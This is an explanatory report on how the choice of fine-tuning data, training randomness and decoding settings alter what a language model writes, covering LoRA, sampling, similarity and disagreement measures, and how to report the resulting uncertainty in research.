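# How the choice of fine-tuning data changes what a language model writes, and what this means for research

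## What is a fine-tuned language model, and how do researchers use one as an instrument?

A fine-tuned language model is a general-purpose text predictor trained further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Researchers use such models to extract data from documents, sort texts into categories, and predict what people will say or do. Many other sets of texts would usually have suited the same purpose, and each would have produced a somewhat different model. Whether the difference matters for a finding depends on how training turns texts into a model and how the model then produces words.

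### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" is a likely next word and "wasn't" is unlikely. To write a text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special end token.

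The probabilities come from a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Pretraining sets these numbers. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the network produces its probabilities, and the training program compares them with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82 and a probability of 0.08 gives a loss of 2.53. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats the process.

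A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does little else. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which an early GPT model, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, wrote "The small dog crossed the road."

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning carries on with the same procedure on a smaller set of examples. In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the starting weights as $\Phi_0$ and the training set as $N$ pairs of a context $x_i$ and a desired text $y_i$. Training then looks for the change in weights, $\Delta\Phi$, that makes this sum as large as possible:

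$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log P_{\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi}\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

The training objective is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each token of the desired text in each example, given everything before that token. Only the chosen examples count toward this sum, so replacing some of them slightly changes the objective.

Commercial developers also fine-tune models. In instruction tuning, they train a model that only continues text to answer requests, using instructions paired with good responses. Barolo therefore uses the term *base model* only for a model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Researchers often start from a released model that already follows instructions, so it is more useful to define the base model as whatever pretrained model the fine-tuning starts from.

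Full fine-tuning of a large model needs a great deal of memory, and it leaves behind a complete new copy of the weights each time. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, avoids both costs. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, $L$ and $M$, whose product serves as the correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,L M$$

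The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. *LLM Evaluation and Fine-tuning*, a handbook chapter for researchers, gives the example of a 768 by 768 matrix, which holds about 590,000 numbers. At rank 16, the two thin matrices together hold roughly 25,000. When training starts, $L$ contains only zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the base model, but $M$ contains random numbers, which introduce chance into the training.

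For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. This makes it practical to train the same base model on many sets of examples, which researchers must do to measure how the choice of set affects the model.

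Models trained with LoRA do not always perform as well as fully fine-tuned ones. Hu and colleagues found no loss of quality on eight language-understanding tasks, where a RoBERTa model averaged 89.0 with 0.8 million parameters trained and 88.9 with all 355 million trained, but later comparisons are less favourable. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews work by Biderman and colleagues on Llama-2-7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning, and rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a large gap for Qwen3-8B in an experiment with 2,700 insurance-claim conversations, where a rank-128 adapter scored 2.10 on task success and full fine-tuning scored 4.47.

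*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that instruction tuning with LoRA shifts the token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, and that the outcome depends more heavily on the learning rate (the size of each training step). The smaller shift away from the base model might mean that LoRA models trained on different examples also stay closer to each other, but this is a guess. Researchers should not treat a result about one method as a result about the other.

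### One selection from a larger pool

In the handbook chapter's example, a researcher has several thousand abstracts from economics, environmental science and computational biology, and wants to sort them by field and trace how each field took up machine learning. A general-purpose model makes consistent errors, such as placing environmental modelling papers under physics, so the researcher labels some abstracts by hand and fine-tunes the model on them.

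Suppose a researcher has 5,000 abstracts but time to label only 500. There are more than 10 to the power of 700 different sets of 500 to choose from. Many would be poor, with one field nearly absent, but an enormous number would satisfy any sensible selection rule. Another database or cut-off year would also have supplied other abstracts, and a colleague might have labelled the borderline ones differently. *LLM Evaluation and Fine-tuning* calls the labelled data "a research artifact" and asks researchers to report how they built it, what the labelling guidelines were, and where annotators disagreed. That is sound advice, but even a full description of one set does not show what another would have produced.

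### From probabilities to words

The trained network outputs only probabilities for the next token. A decoding method then selects the tokens, and the choice of method can change the text a good deal.

The network first produces a raw score $z_i$, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and a setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how sharply they favour the top candidates:

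$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work this out for a toy vocabulary of four words after "So long and thanks for":

| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

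Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so in principle the same model and prompt always produce the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 "the" comes up a third of the time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a difference of one word can lead to very different texts.

Both methods have known faults in longer texts. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue a mock news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that looks for the most probable sequence as a whole, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling produced text that became incoherent. They attributed the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together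 get picked too often.

Two common remedies cut off the tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2 in the table's τ = 1 column, "all" rises to 0.57 and "the" to 0.43. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "your" is also kept, because "all" and "the" add up to only 0.77, and the three probabilities rescale to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Unlike top-k, top-p therefore keeps more tokens when many continuations are plausible and fewer when one dominates.

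For classification and similar tasks, Barolo suggests low temperatures, between 0.3 and 0.7, and asks researchers to report the values they use. Researchers cannot always set the temperature, however. GPT-5, for example, no longer accepts one. A labelling study can also avoid random sampling by comparing the probabilities of the candidate labels, such as "positive" and "negative", instead of generating text.

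### Four uses in research

Suppose a materials scientist wants the processing conditions from ten thousand papers. The scientist marks up a few hundred passages by hand and fine-tunes a model on them. The model then does fact extraction, which means turning a sentence such as "we annealed the films at 450 °C for two hours" into a table row with a temperature and a duration. The scientist uses these rows as the dataset without anyone reading most of the papers.

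Labelling texts for statistics works in much the same way, except that the output is a category. Jurafsky and Martin mention a study in which Card and colleagues parsed speeches by US politicians to see when the politicians framed immigrants as contributing to society and when they talked of excluding them. A fine-tuned model could assign such a label to each passage. The researcher would then count the labels by party or decade and test whether the counts differ, using each label in place of a human reader's judgement.

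Researchers can also use a model in place of the people they study. A model can predict what one person will do next, as the LABOR-LLM project does with workers' next jobs. A model trained on a group's texts can also answer survey questions in the group's place. A researcher might ask it an opinion question a thousand times and report the share of "agree" answers as an estimate for the group.

In the fourth use, researchers study the model itself. A safety researcher might fine-tune a model on code with security holes, then check whether its answers on unrelated subjects have become harmful. The finding would be that training on this kind of data produces this kind of behaviour. That claim covers a whole class of training sets, though the experiment may have used only one.

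### What an output depends on

Besides the prompt, five things determine what a fine-tuned model writes:

- $S$, the training subset: the examples used for fine-tuning, seen as one selection from a larger pool.
- $A$, the base model.
- $R$, training randomness: the initial values of new weights, the order of the examples, and similar chance factors in a training run.
- $D$, the generation settings, such as temperature and top-p.
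- $U$, the sampling draw: the random numbers that pick the tokens.

The first three go into training and yield a set of weights, $\theta$. The last two come in when the model answers a prompt $x$ with a text $y$:

$$\theta = T(S, A, R), \qquad y = G(x, \theta, D, U)$$

The function $T$ represents the training recipe, which includes the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. $R$ is the randomness in training, and $U$ is the randomness in generation. Greedy decoding doesn't involve $U$ because it always picks the most likely next token. Researchers can fix $R$ or $U$ by setting a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

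Sensitivity to $S$ is then the change in a stated property of the output when $S$ changes and the other inputs stay the same. Researchers need to state the property because sensitivity can differ from one property to another. For example, two models may word every reply differently but give the same labels, or disagree on many labels but produce the same total.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements under equally acceptable conditions give the same result, and validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable, because weighing the same person repeatedly gives the same reading, but it is not a valid measure of weight.

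Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *From Traces to Measures*, apply this pair of ideas from psychology to language models. They point out that people watched the mercury in a thermometer because its expansion was a sign of temperature. A model's rating of how certain a writer sounds is likewise a noisy sign of something that nobody can observe directly. They advise checking reliability first, by putting the same question to the model in several wordings, because an inconsistent measure is unlikely to agree with anything else. This test varies $x$ but not the model, so a rating that holds steady across every wording can still change with a different $S$.

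A consistent answer can also be wrong. Under greedy decoding, the model that labels an environmental modelling abstract as physics will give it the same label on every run. Retraining on other subsets may not expose the mistake. If one annotator labelled the whole pool and consistently misread one kind of abstract, every subset will contain that mistake and the resulting models may agree on it. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two models trained on equally acceptable subsets label an abstract differently and only one label can be correct, at least one of the models is wrong.

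Two subsets are equally acceptable when the researcher would have had no reason to prefer one before seeing any results, because they come from the same source, have the same size, and follow the same rules for inclusion and labelling. Suppose the researcher with the abstracts reports that economics took up the vocabulary of machine learning earlier than environmental science did. That finding depends on labels from one model, which was fine-tuned on 500 of the 5,000 abstracts. Would the study have reached the same result with another equally acceptable $S$?

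## How can one tell whether two models write differently?

One can test this directly by fine-tuning a second model on another 500 abstracts, giving both models the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The result can depend on how one measures the difference. One also needs to know how much the outputs vary between runs of the same model, because a model that samples its words can produce different text from the same input.

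### Comparing two texts

Exact match is the share of inputs on which two outputs are identical, character for character. It suits labels and extracted values, provided the researcher first removes trivial differences such as a missing space in "450 °C". It is nearly useless for longer texts, because a small sample of completions may contain no duplicates (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024, *Model Equality Testing*). Identical outputs can also prove little. For example, people asked to complete "as busy as a" will often choose the same word because few words fit (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*).

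Measures of word overlap give partial credit for shared words. ROUGE-1, for example, is the share of a reference text's words that also occur in the other text. Suppose the reference is the ten-word sentence "We annealed the films at 450 °C for two hours". A version that changes 450 to 540 gets the temperature wrong but still scores 0.9, while "Annealing lasted 120 minutes at 450 °C" scores only 0.3 with the correct temperature and duration.

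BLEU, a measure from machine translation, works in the other direction. It takes the share $p_n$ of the output's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the reference, usually for $n$ from 1 to 4, and combines the shares with weights $w_n$:

$$\text{BLEU} = B\cdot\exp\left(\sum_n w_n \log p_n\right)$$

The factor $B$ lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. The version with the wrong temperature has shares of 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, which give a BLEU of 0.66 when weighted equally. The correct paraphrase scores zero because it has no run of four words in common with the reference.

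Cosine similarity of embeddings is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and its developers train it so that texts with related content get similar vectors. For vectors $u$ and $v$ the similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

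A high cosine similarity between the embeddings of two texts does not guarantee that they say the same thing. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked annotators to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. The cosine similarity of whole answers correlated at 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised this to 0.606, and even BLEU, which only measures overlap in wording, reached 0.538. The cosine similarity of whole answers had no significant correlation with the ratings of form, which depended mostly on features such as lists and length. One pair scored 0.852 although the annotators gave it three out of five for meaning and one for form. Ninety pairs is a small sample, so the order of the measures is uncertain. Still, a materials scientist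 who wants to know whether two models extract the same temperature should compare the temperatures directly rather than rely on the cosine similarity of the answers.

### Why a score needs a baseline

Answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary whoever writes them, so their cosine similarity tends to be high. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike different models' answers are, used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts as its reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs have a median cosine of only about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief, had medians of 0.70 to 0.72. If two fine-tuned models answer the same prompts with an average cosine of 0.75, their answers are therefore only slightly more similar by this measure than answers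 that express different ideas.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers from each of 23 models to 390 prompts in 13 languages, and compared them with answers that people had written.

| Pair of texts | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to unrelated prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people, same prompt | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
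| Different ideas, same prompt | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two models, same prompt | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| One model sampled twice, same prompt | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

These figures all come from the same embedding model, but the prompts differ and some figures are medians while others are means, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Scores also depend on the embedding model and the task. With another embedding model, Davey and colleagues got 0.727 for two people instead of 0.657. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientific hypotheses from a single model had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 on one set of papers, while those from different companies' models had an average of 0.64. No fixed threshold can therefore separate "the same" from "different", so a study has to measure its own baseline.

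Qiu and colleagues put several measures on a common scale by turning each into a distance $D$ and computing

$$\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two answers from one model, $D_{\text{between}}$ the distance between answers from two models, and $D_{\text{random}}$ the distance between randomly paired answers. A value of 1 means that answers from two models differ no more than answers from the same model. Across 18 models the value was 0.905 for embedding cosine and 0.341 for BLEU, so the same answers looked almost interchangeable by the first measure but clearly distinct by the second.

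Those were models from different developers or generations. For two models fine-tuned on different subsets, sampling each one repeatedly shows only the effect of the sampling draw, $U$. To measure training randomness, $R$, the researcher also has to train again on the *same* subset with a new random seed. A difference between the two models is evidence that the subset, $S$, matters only if it is larger than the difference between models trained on the same subset. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the spread between reseeded runs as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". Greedy decoding removes $U$ in principle, but *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that repeating a greedy evaluation with identical prompts did not give exactly the same scores.

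A similarity score can easily get the wrong name. In an early example, Sulimov's (2024) thesis, *Prompt-Efficient Fine-Tuning for GPT-like Deep Models to Reduce Hallucination*, reports a "reproducibility score" of 0.84 for MS-GPT, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on papers about mass spectrometry, and 0.83 for GPT-2 itself (p = 0.03). Sulimov asked each model to define technical terms, with and without the words "in mass spectrometry", and took the cosine similarity between the two answers. This measures sensitivity to the prompt, so a model that gave the same reply to every prompt would score 1. It involves no retraining, so it cannot show whether another set of papers would have produced a different MS-GPT.

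### Comparing whole samples of text

When models sample their words, comparing a few hundred texts from each model is often more informative than comparing one text with another. The researcher can count how often each model uses each word and compare the two distributions, $p$ and $q$. The L1 distance, $\sum_w |p(w)-q(w)|$, adds up the differences in share and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for models with no words in common. In the example "So long and thanks for", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 shifts the probabilities of the four candidate words by an L1 distance of 0.30. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$, gives more weight to words that one model uses and the other almost never does. The divergence for the same temperature change is about 0.11.

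Word counts ignore order, so "prices raised wages" and "wages raised prices" look the same. Other features can capture some of what word counts miss. *You've Changed* (2025) computes linguistic features for each text and compares their distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test can detect a change in spread even when the average stays the same.

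Gao and colleagues use a distance that has the baseline built in. Given any suitable measure of similarity $k$ between two texts, the maximum mean discrepancy between models $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\text{MMD}=\overline{k}(P,P)+\overline{k}(Q,Q)-2\,\overline{k}(P,Q)$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of texts. If the two models write alike, pairs from different models are as similar as pairs from the same model and the result is zero. With cosine as $k$, the averages of Davey and colleagues would give 0.857 + 0.857 − 2 × 0.750 = 0.214. To judge whether a value could be chance, the researcher shuffles the texts between the two samples many times and sees how often the shuffled value is as large.

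Gao and colleagues defined $k$ as the number of positions at which two texts have the same token. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on sets of 1,000 examples and compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with those of the original model. After one pass through the data, only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the data was computer code. A test can therefore detect changes that may not matter to a study. Because the experiment compares a model before and after fine-tuning, it does not show how far apart two fine-tuned models would be.

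Another way to tell two models apart is to train a classifier on texts from both and test whether it can predict which model wrote texts it has not seen. With equal numbers from each model, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The test texts should answer prompts that were not used for the training texts, or the classifier may learn topics instead of styles. A high score can reflect a trivial difference. Of the 25 features that Qiu and colleagues measured, stock openings and closings separated models most sharply, so a classifier might identify the model from the last line alone. A score of 50 percent means that this classifier found no difference with this much text, but a better classifier might find one.

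Researchers usually care most about the quantity their study reports, such as the share of abstracts that use machine learning or the year in which a field took it up. They can compute that quantity with each model and compare the results. Both models should process the same texts, so that the difficulty of the texts largely cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The standard error of the difference between two typical models falls from about 6 percentage points to 4 when researchers compare the models problem by problem, and to 1 or 2 when they also average over repeated answers. However, the reported quantity can stay about the same even when many individual outputs change.

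### When the outputs are labels

Suppose three models, each fine-tuned on a different subset, judge whether five abstracts use machine learning. Each model gives a probability of "yes", and the label is "yes" when the probability is above 0.5.

| Abstract | Correct label | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pairwise disagreement | Prediction variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 (yes) | 0.55 (yes) | 0.90 (yes) | 0 | 0.0317 |
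| 2 | yes | 0.80 (yes) | 0.90 (yes) | 0.40 (no) | 0.67 | 0.0467 |
| 3 | no | 0.52 (yes) | 0.48 (no) | 0.47 (no) | 0.67 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | no | 0.20 (no) | 0.80 (yes) | 0.20 (no) | 0.67 | 0.0800 |
| 5 | no | 0.10 (no) | 0.05 (no) | 0.15 (no) | 0 | 0.0017 |

Every model gets four of the five right. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake et al., 2025) collects several measures for cases like this, where models of similar accuracy contradict each other. In these measures, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of $m$ models, $f(x)$ is a model's probability, $\hat f(x)$ is its label, and $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

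Arbitrariness is the share of the $n$ inputs on which at least two models disagree:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left[\exists f,f'\in\mathcal{F}:\hat f(x_i)\neq\hat f'(x_i)\right]$$

The models disagree on abstracts 2, 3 and 4, so $A = 3/5 = 0.6$. Adding models can raise $A$ but never lower it, so comparing $A$ between a study of three models and a study of thirty is unfair.

Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that could change if another model replaced a chosen reference model $f_0$:

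$$D(f_0)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left[\hat f(x_i)\neq\hat f_0(x_i)\right]$$

With model 1 as the reference, model 2 labels abstracts 3 and 4 differently and model 3 labels abstracts 2 and 3 differently, so $D$ = 2/5 = 0.4. $D$ is useful to a researcher who has published results from one model and wants to know what fraction of the labels would change with a different model.

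Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of models that disagree on a given input:

$$PD(x)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{f\neq f'}\mathbb{I}\left[\hat f(x)\neq\hat f'(x)\right]$$

On abstract 2, models 1 and 2 agree but model 3 disagrees with both, so two of the three pairs disagree. The average share of disagreeing pairs over all five abstracts is 0.4.

Prediction variance uses the probabilities instead of the labels:

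$$PV(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\left(f(x)-\bar f(x)\right)^2$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the models' average probability. The two kinds of measure can point in opposite directions. On abstract 3 the models are almost unanimous that the case is a toss-up, yet their labels conflict. On abstract 1 their labels agree, but model 2 came close to saying no.

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines disagreement as the expected squared difference between the predictions of two models trained on independent samples, which closely fits the question about subsets. For models 1 and 2 in the table, the average squared difference is 0.107. Because each model has its own training run, this kind of comparison captures the effects of $S$ and $R$ together.

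The accuracy of two models limits how often they can disagree but does not determine it. Every disagreement involves at least one error, so two models that are each right 80 percent of the time can disagree on anything from none of the inputs to 40 percent. The toy models reach that maximum. The rate of disagreement, in turn, does not determine the reported quantity, which is the share of abstracts labelled "yes". Models 1 and 2 disagree on two of the five abstracts, yet both label 60 percent "yes", while model 3 labels only 20 percent "yes". The correct share is 40 percent.

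### The dataset as one random draw

Hamman and colleagues count a model as a competitor only if its error is at most slightly higher than a reference model's. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) argue in *Observational Multiplicity* that a training dataset is one random draw from a process that could have produced a different one. In their view, applying the same procedure to that other dataset would have been just as justified, even if the resulting model scored worse. They call the resulting variety of models observational multiplicity. The definition of equally acceptable subsets rests on the same view.

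They work out one case in detail, in which the examples stay the same and only the labels could have been different. Of a hundred borrowers with the same income and history, perhaps ten will default, and the dataset records which ones did. Borderline abstracts are similar if an annotator might have labelled them either way. If $f_{D'}$ is the model trained on a dataset $D'$ with freshly drawn labels, the *regret* of an example is the variance of its predicted probability:

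$$\text{Regret}(x_i)=\text{Var}_{D'}\left[f_{D'}(x_i)\right]$$

Nobody can rerun history to get new labels, so George and colleagues simulate them:

1. Train a model on the observed labels and record its probability $p_i$ for each example.
2. Draw a new label for each example, "yes" with probability $p_i$.
3. Train a new model on the same examples with the new labels, and record its probabilities.
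4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The variance of an example's recorded probabilities is its estimated regret.

The estimate is generally biased because it uses the first model's probabilities in place of the true ones. If that model gives every example a probability of 0 or 1, each draw produces the same labels and the estimated regret is zero, however uncertain the cases are. An overconfident language model would probably cause a milder form of this problem.

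George and colleagues tested the method using the features of three real datasets, on breast cancer, bank marketing and sleep apnoea. They generated the labels from known probabilities so that they could compute the true regret. With 300 redraws, the estimates mostly centred on the true values, but the estimate for a single example could vary widely depending on the original set of labels. In the bank data, the method typically underestimated regret for the examples where it was highest.

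Regret also varies across examples. Take a simple logistic regression in which examples fall into separate groups. For a group of $n$ identical examples with probability $p$, regret is about $p(1-p)/n$. At $p$ = 0.5, the predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.025 in a group of 400 and 0.10 in a group of 25. In a dataset of 13 million home loans, 98 percent had an estimated regret below 0.0001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The highest regret was 0.022, which corresponds to about 15 percentage points.

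None of these experiments used a language model, and redrawing labels covers only part of the change from one $S$ to another. Capturing the rest requires training on different examples.

### How much uncertainty a single model hides

Suppose a study trains models on $K$ subsets, with $R$ training runs on each, and applies every model to its own $N$ texts ($R$ is now a number of runs). The result is the mean over all the outputs. If the subsets, runs and texts are independent draws, its variance is

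$$\text{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{subset}}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{KR}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{KRN}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{subset}}$ is the standard deviation of the expected result across subsets, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation across runs on the same subset, and $\sigma_{\text{text}}$ is the standard deviation across the texts that one model processes. The standard error is the square root of the total.

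Take a study that estimates the share of abstracts using machine learning, with one model and 10,000 texts. A yes-or-no label has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the share is near one half. Let the standard deviation be 0.06 between subsets and 0.03 between runs. A researcher who considers only the texts gets a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000}$ = 0.005. The full figure is

$$\sqrt{0.06^2+0.03^2+\frac{0.5^2}{10{,}000}}=\sqrt{0.004525}\approx 0.067$$

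which is more than thirteen times as large. An estimate of 45 percent would come with a 95 percent interval of 44 to 46 percent by the naive calculation and about 32 to 58 percent by the full one. More texts do not help, because only the last term contains $N$:

| Texts | Naive standard error | Full standard error | How often the naive 95% interval contains the average over subsets and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
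| 100 | 0.050 | 0.084 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.069 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.067 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.067 | 4% |

The last column assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern for other choices that researchers often leave out of their error bars, such as the wording of the prompt and the model that does the scoring. For safety ratings and political ideology, naive standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, naive intervals became less reliable as the sample grew. Messing's studies use a crossed design, in which several models and prompts are applied to the same items. The formula changes for such a design because adding models no longer averages away the variation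 between texts. Only adding texts reduces that part of the error.

The small standard error, 0.005, describes how precisely 10,000 texts estimate what *this* model would report about all such abstracts. A claim about the abstracts themselves should not depend on which acceptable subset the researcher happened to label, so it needs the 0.067, plus an allowance for any error that all the models share. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, make a similar distinction for methods that improve AI agents by rewriting their prompts and other instructions. A researcher judging one finished set of instructions needs to allow only for noise in the evaluation, but one judging the method that produced it must also include the variation between runs of the method. On one benchmark, a comparison based on a single run per method would pick the best of four methods only 33 percent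 of the time, compared with 25 percent for a blind guess.

The three standard deviations also apply to only one quantity. If changing the subset makes a model answer "yes" more often for both economics and environmental science, the share of "yes" answers in each field changes, but the gap between the two shares may hardly change. A study that reports the gap therefore needs the standard deviation of the gap, which takes more than one trained model to estimate.

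## Why does changing the training examples change the text?

Training examples affect a model's text only through its weights. Each example changes the weights a little, and the new weights give slightly different probabilities for the next token. If one token changes, the model continues from a different context, and the rest of the text may change too.

### From a training example to a token

At each training step $t$, the program takes a small batch of examples, $B_t$, and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient has one number per weight, which tells how fast the loss on that example would rise if the weight increased. The program then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a paper on predicting the effects of training data, write the step in a form that includes the choice of examples:

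$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\sum_{i\in B_t}w_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(e_i;\theta_t)$$

Here $e_i$ is an example, $\ell$ is its loss and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The factor $w_i$ is 1 if the example is in the training subset and 0 otherwise. Setting one $w_i$ to 0 removes that example's direct contribution to the weight updates. It also slightly changes every later step, because the program computes those gradients at different weights.

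A training example has a stronger effect when the model predicted it badly. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $p-1$ for the token that actually came next and $p$ for every other token. After "So long and thanks for", the toy model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If a training example continues with "the", the derivative is −0.67 for "the" and 0.44 for "all". If training could adjust the logits directly, a step of 0.3 would raise the logit of "the" from 0.9 to 1.10 and lower that of "all" from 1.2 to 1.07, making "the" the most likely next token. But training adjusts the weights, and the network uses the same weights in every context, so the example also shifts probabilities after phrases that it does not contain.

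A token that the model already expects has little effect on training. If the model gives the token a probability $p$ of 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's logit is only −0.01. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect by comparing the usual loss, $-\log p$, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradient of the usual loss is $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, so it almost vanishes when $p$ is close to 1. Swapping one routine abstract for another may therefore change the model less than swapping in an unusual one.

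### One changed token

Suppose a model is about to write either "rose", with a logit of 2.0, or "increased", with a logit of 1.9, and no other token is plausible. Training on a different subset shifts the difference between the logits by 0.2, so "increased" now leads by 0.1. The probability of "rose" falls only from 0.525 to 0.475, but greedy decoding switches from always writing "rose" to always writing "increased". If "rose" had led by 4.0, the same shift would have lowered its probability from 0.982 to 0.978, and greedy decoding would still have chosen it. With sampling at a temperature of 1, the output changes more gradually. In the close case, about 5 percent of draws change if both models use the same random numbers.

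Two models have more chances to choose different tokens in a longer text. If they have a 1 percent chance of choosing differently at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that two texts of $n$ tokens differ somewhere is $1-0.99^n$, or about 87 percent for 200 tokens.

| Chance of a different token at each step | 1 token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
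| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Independence is a rough assumption because disagreements cluster. The top tokens may be nearly tied throughout the response to one prompt, while both models strongly favor the same tokens on another. If half the prompts had a 2 percent chance of disagreement per step and the other half had none, the average would still be 1 percent, but only 49 percent of the texts would diverge. Greedy decoding involves no randomness once the two models are fixed, so the 1 percent can only be an average over prompts or over pairs of models.

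The calculation also stops at the first difference. After that, each model is continuing a different text, and the two outputs can drift further apart or return to the same content in different words, such as "two hours" and "120 minutes". When the task is to extract facts from a passage, both models still have that passage in the prompt, which can bring them back to the same values.

### Estimating the effect of one example

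Retraining a model without an example shows that example's effect, but this requires a full training run for each example. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the method from robust statistics.

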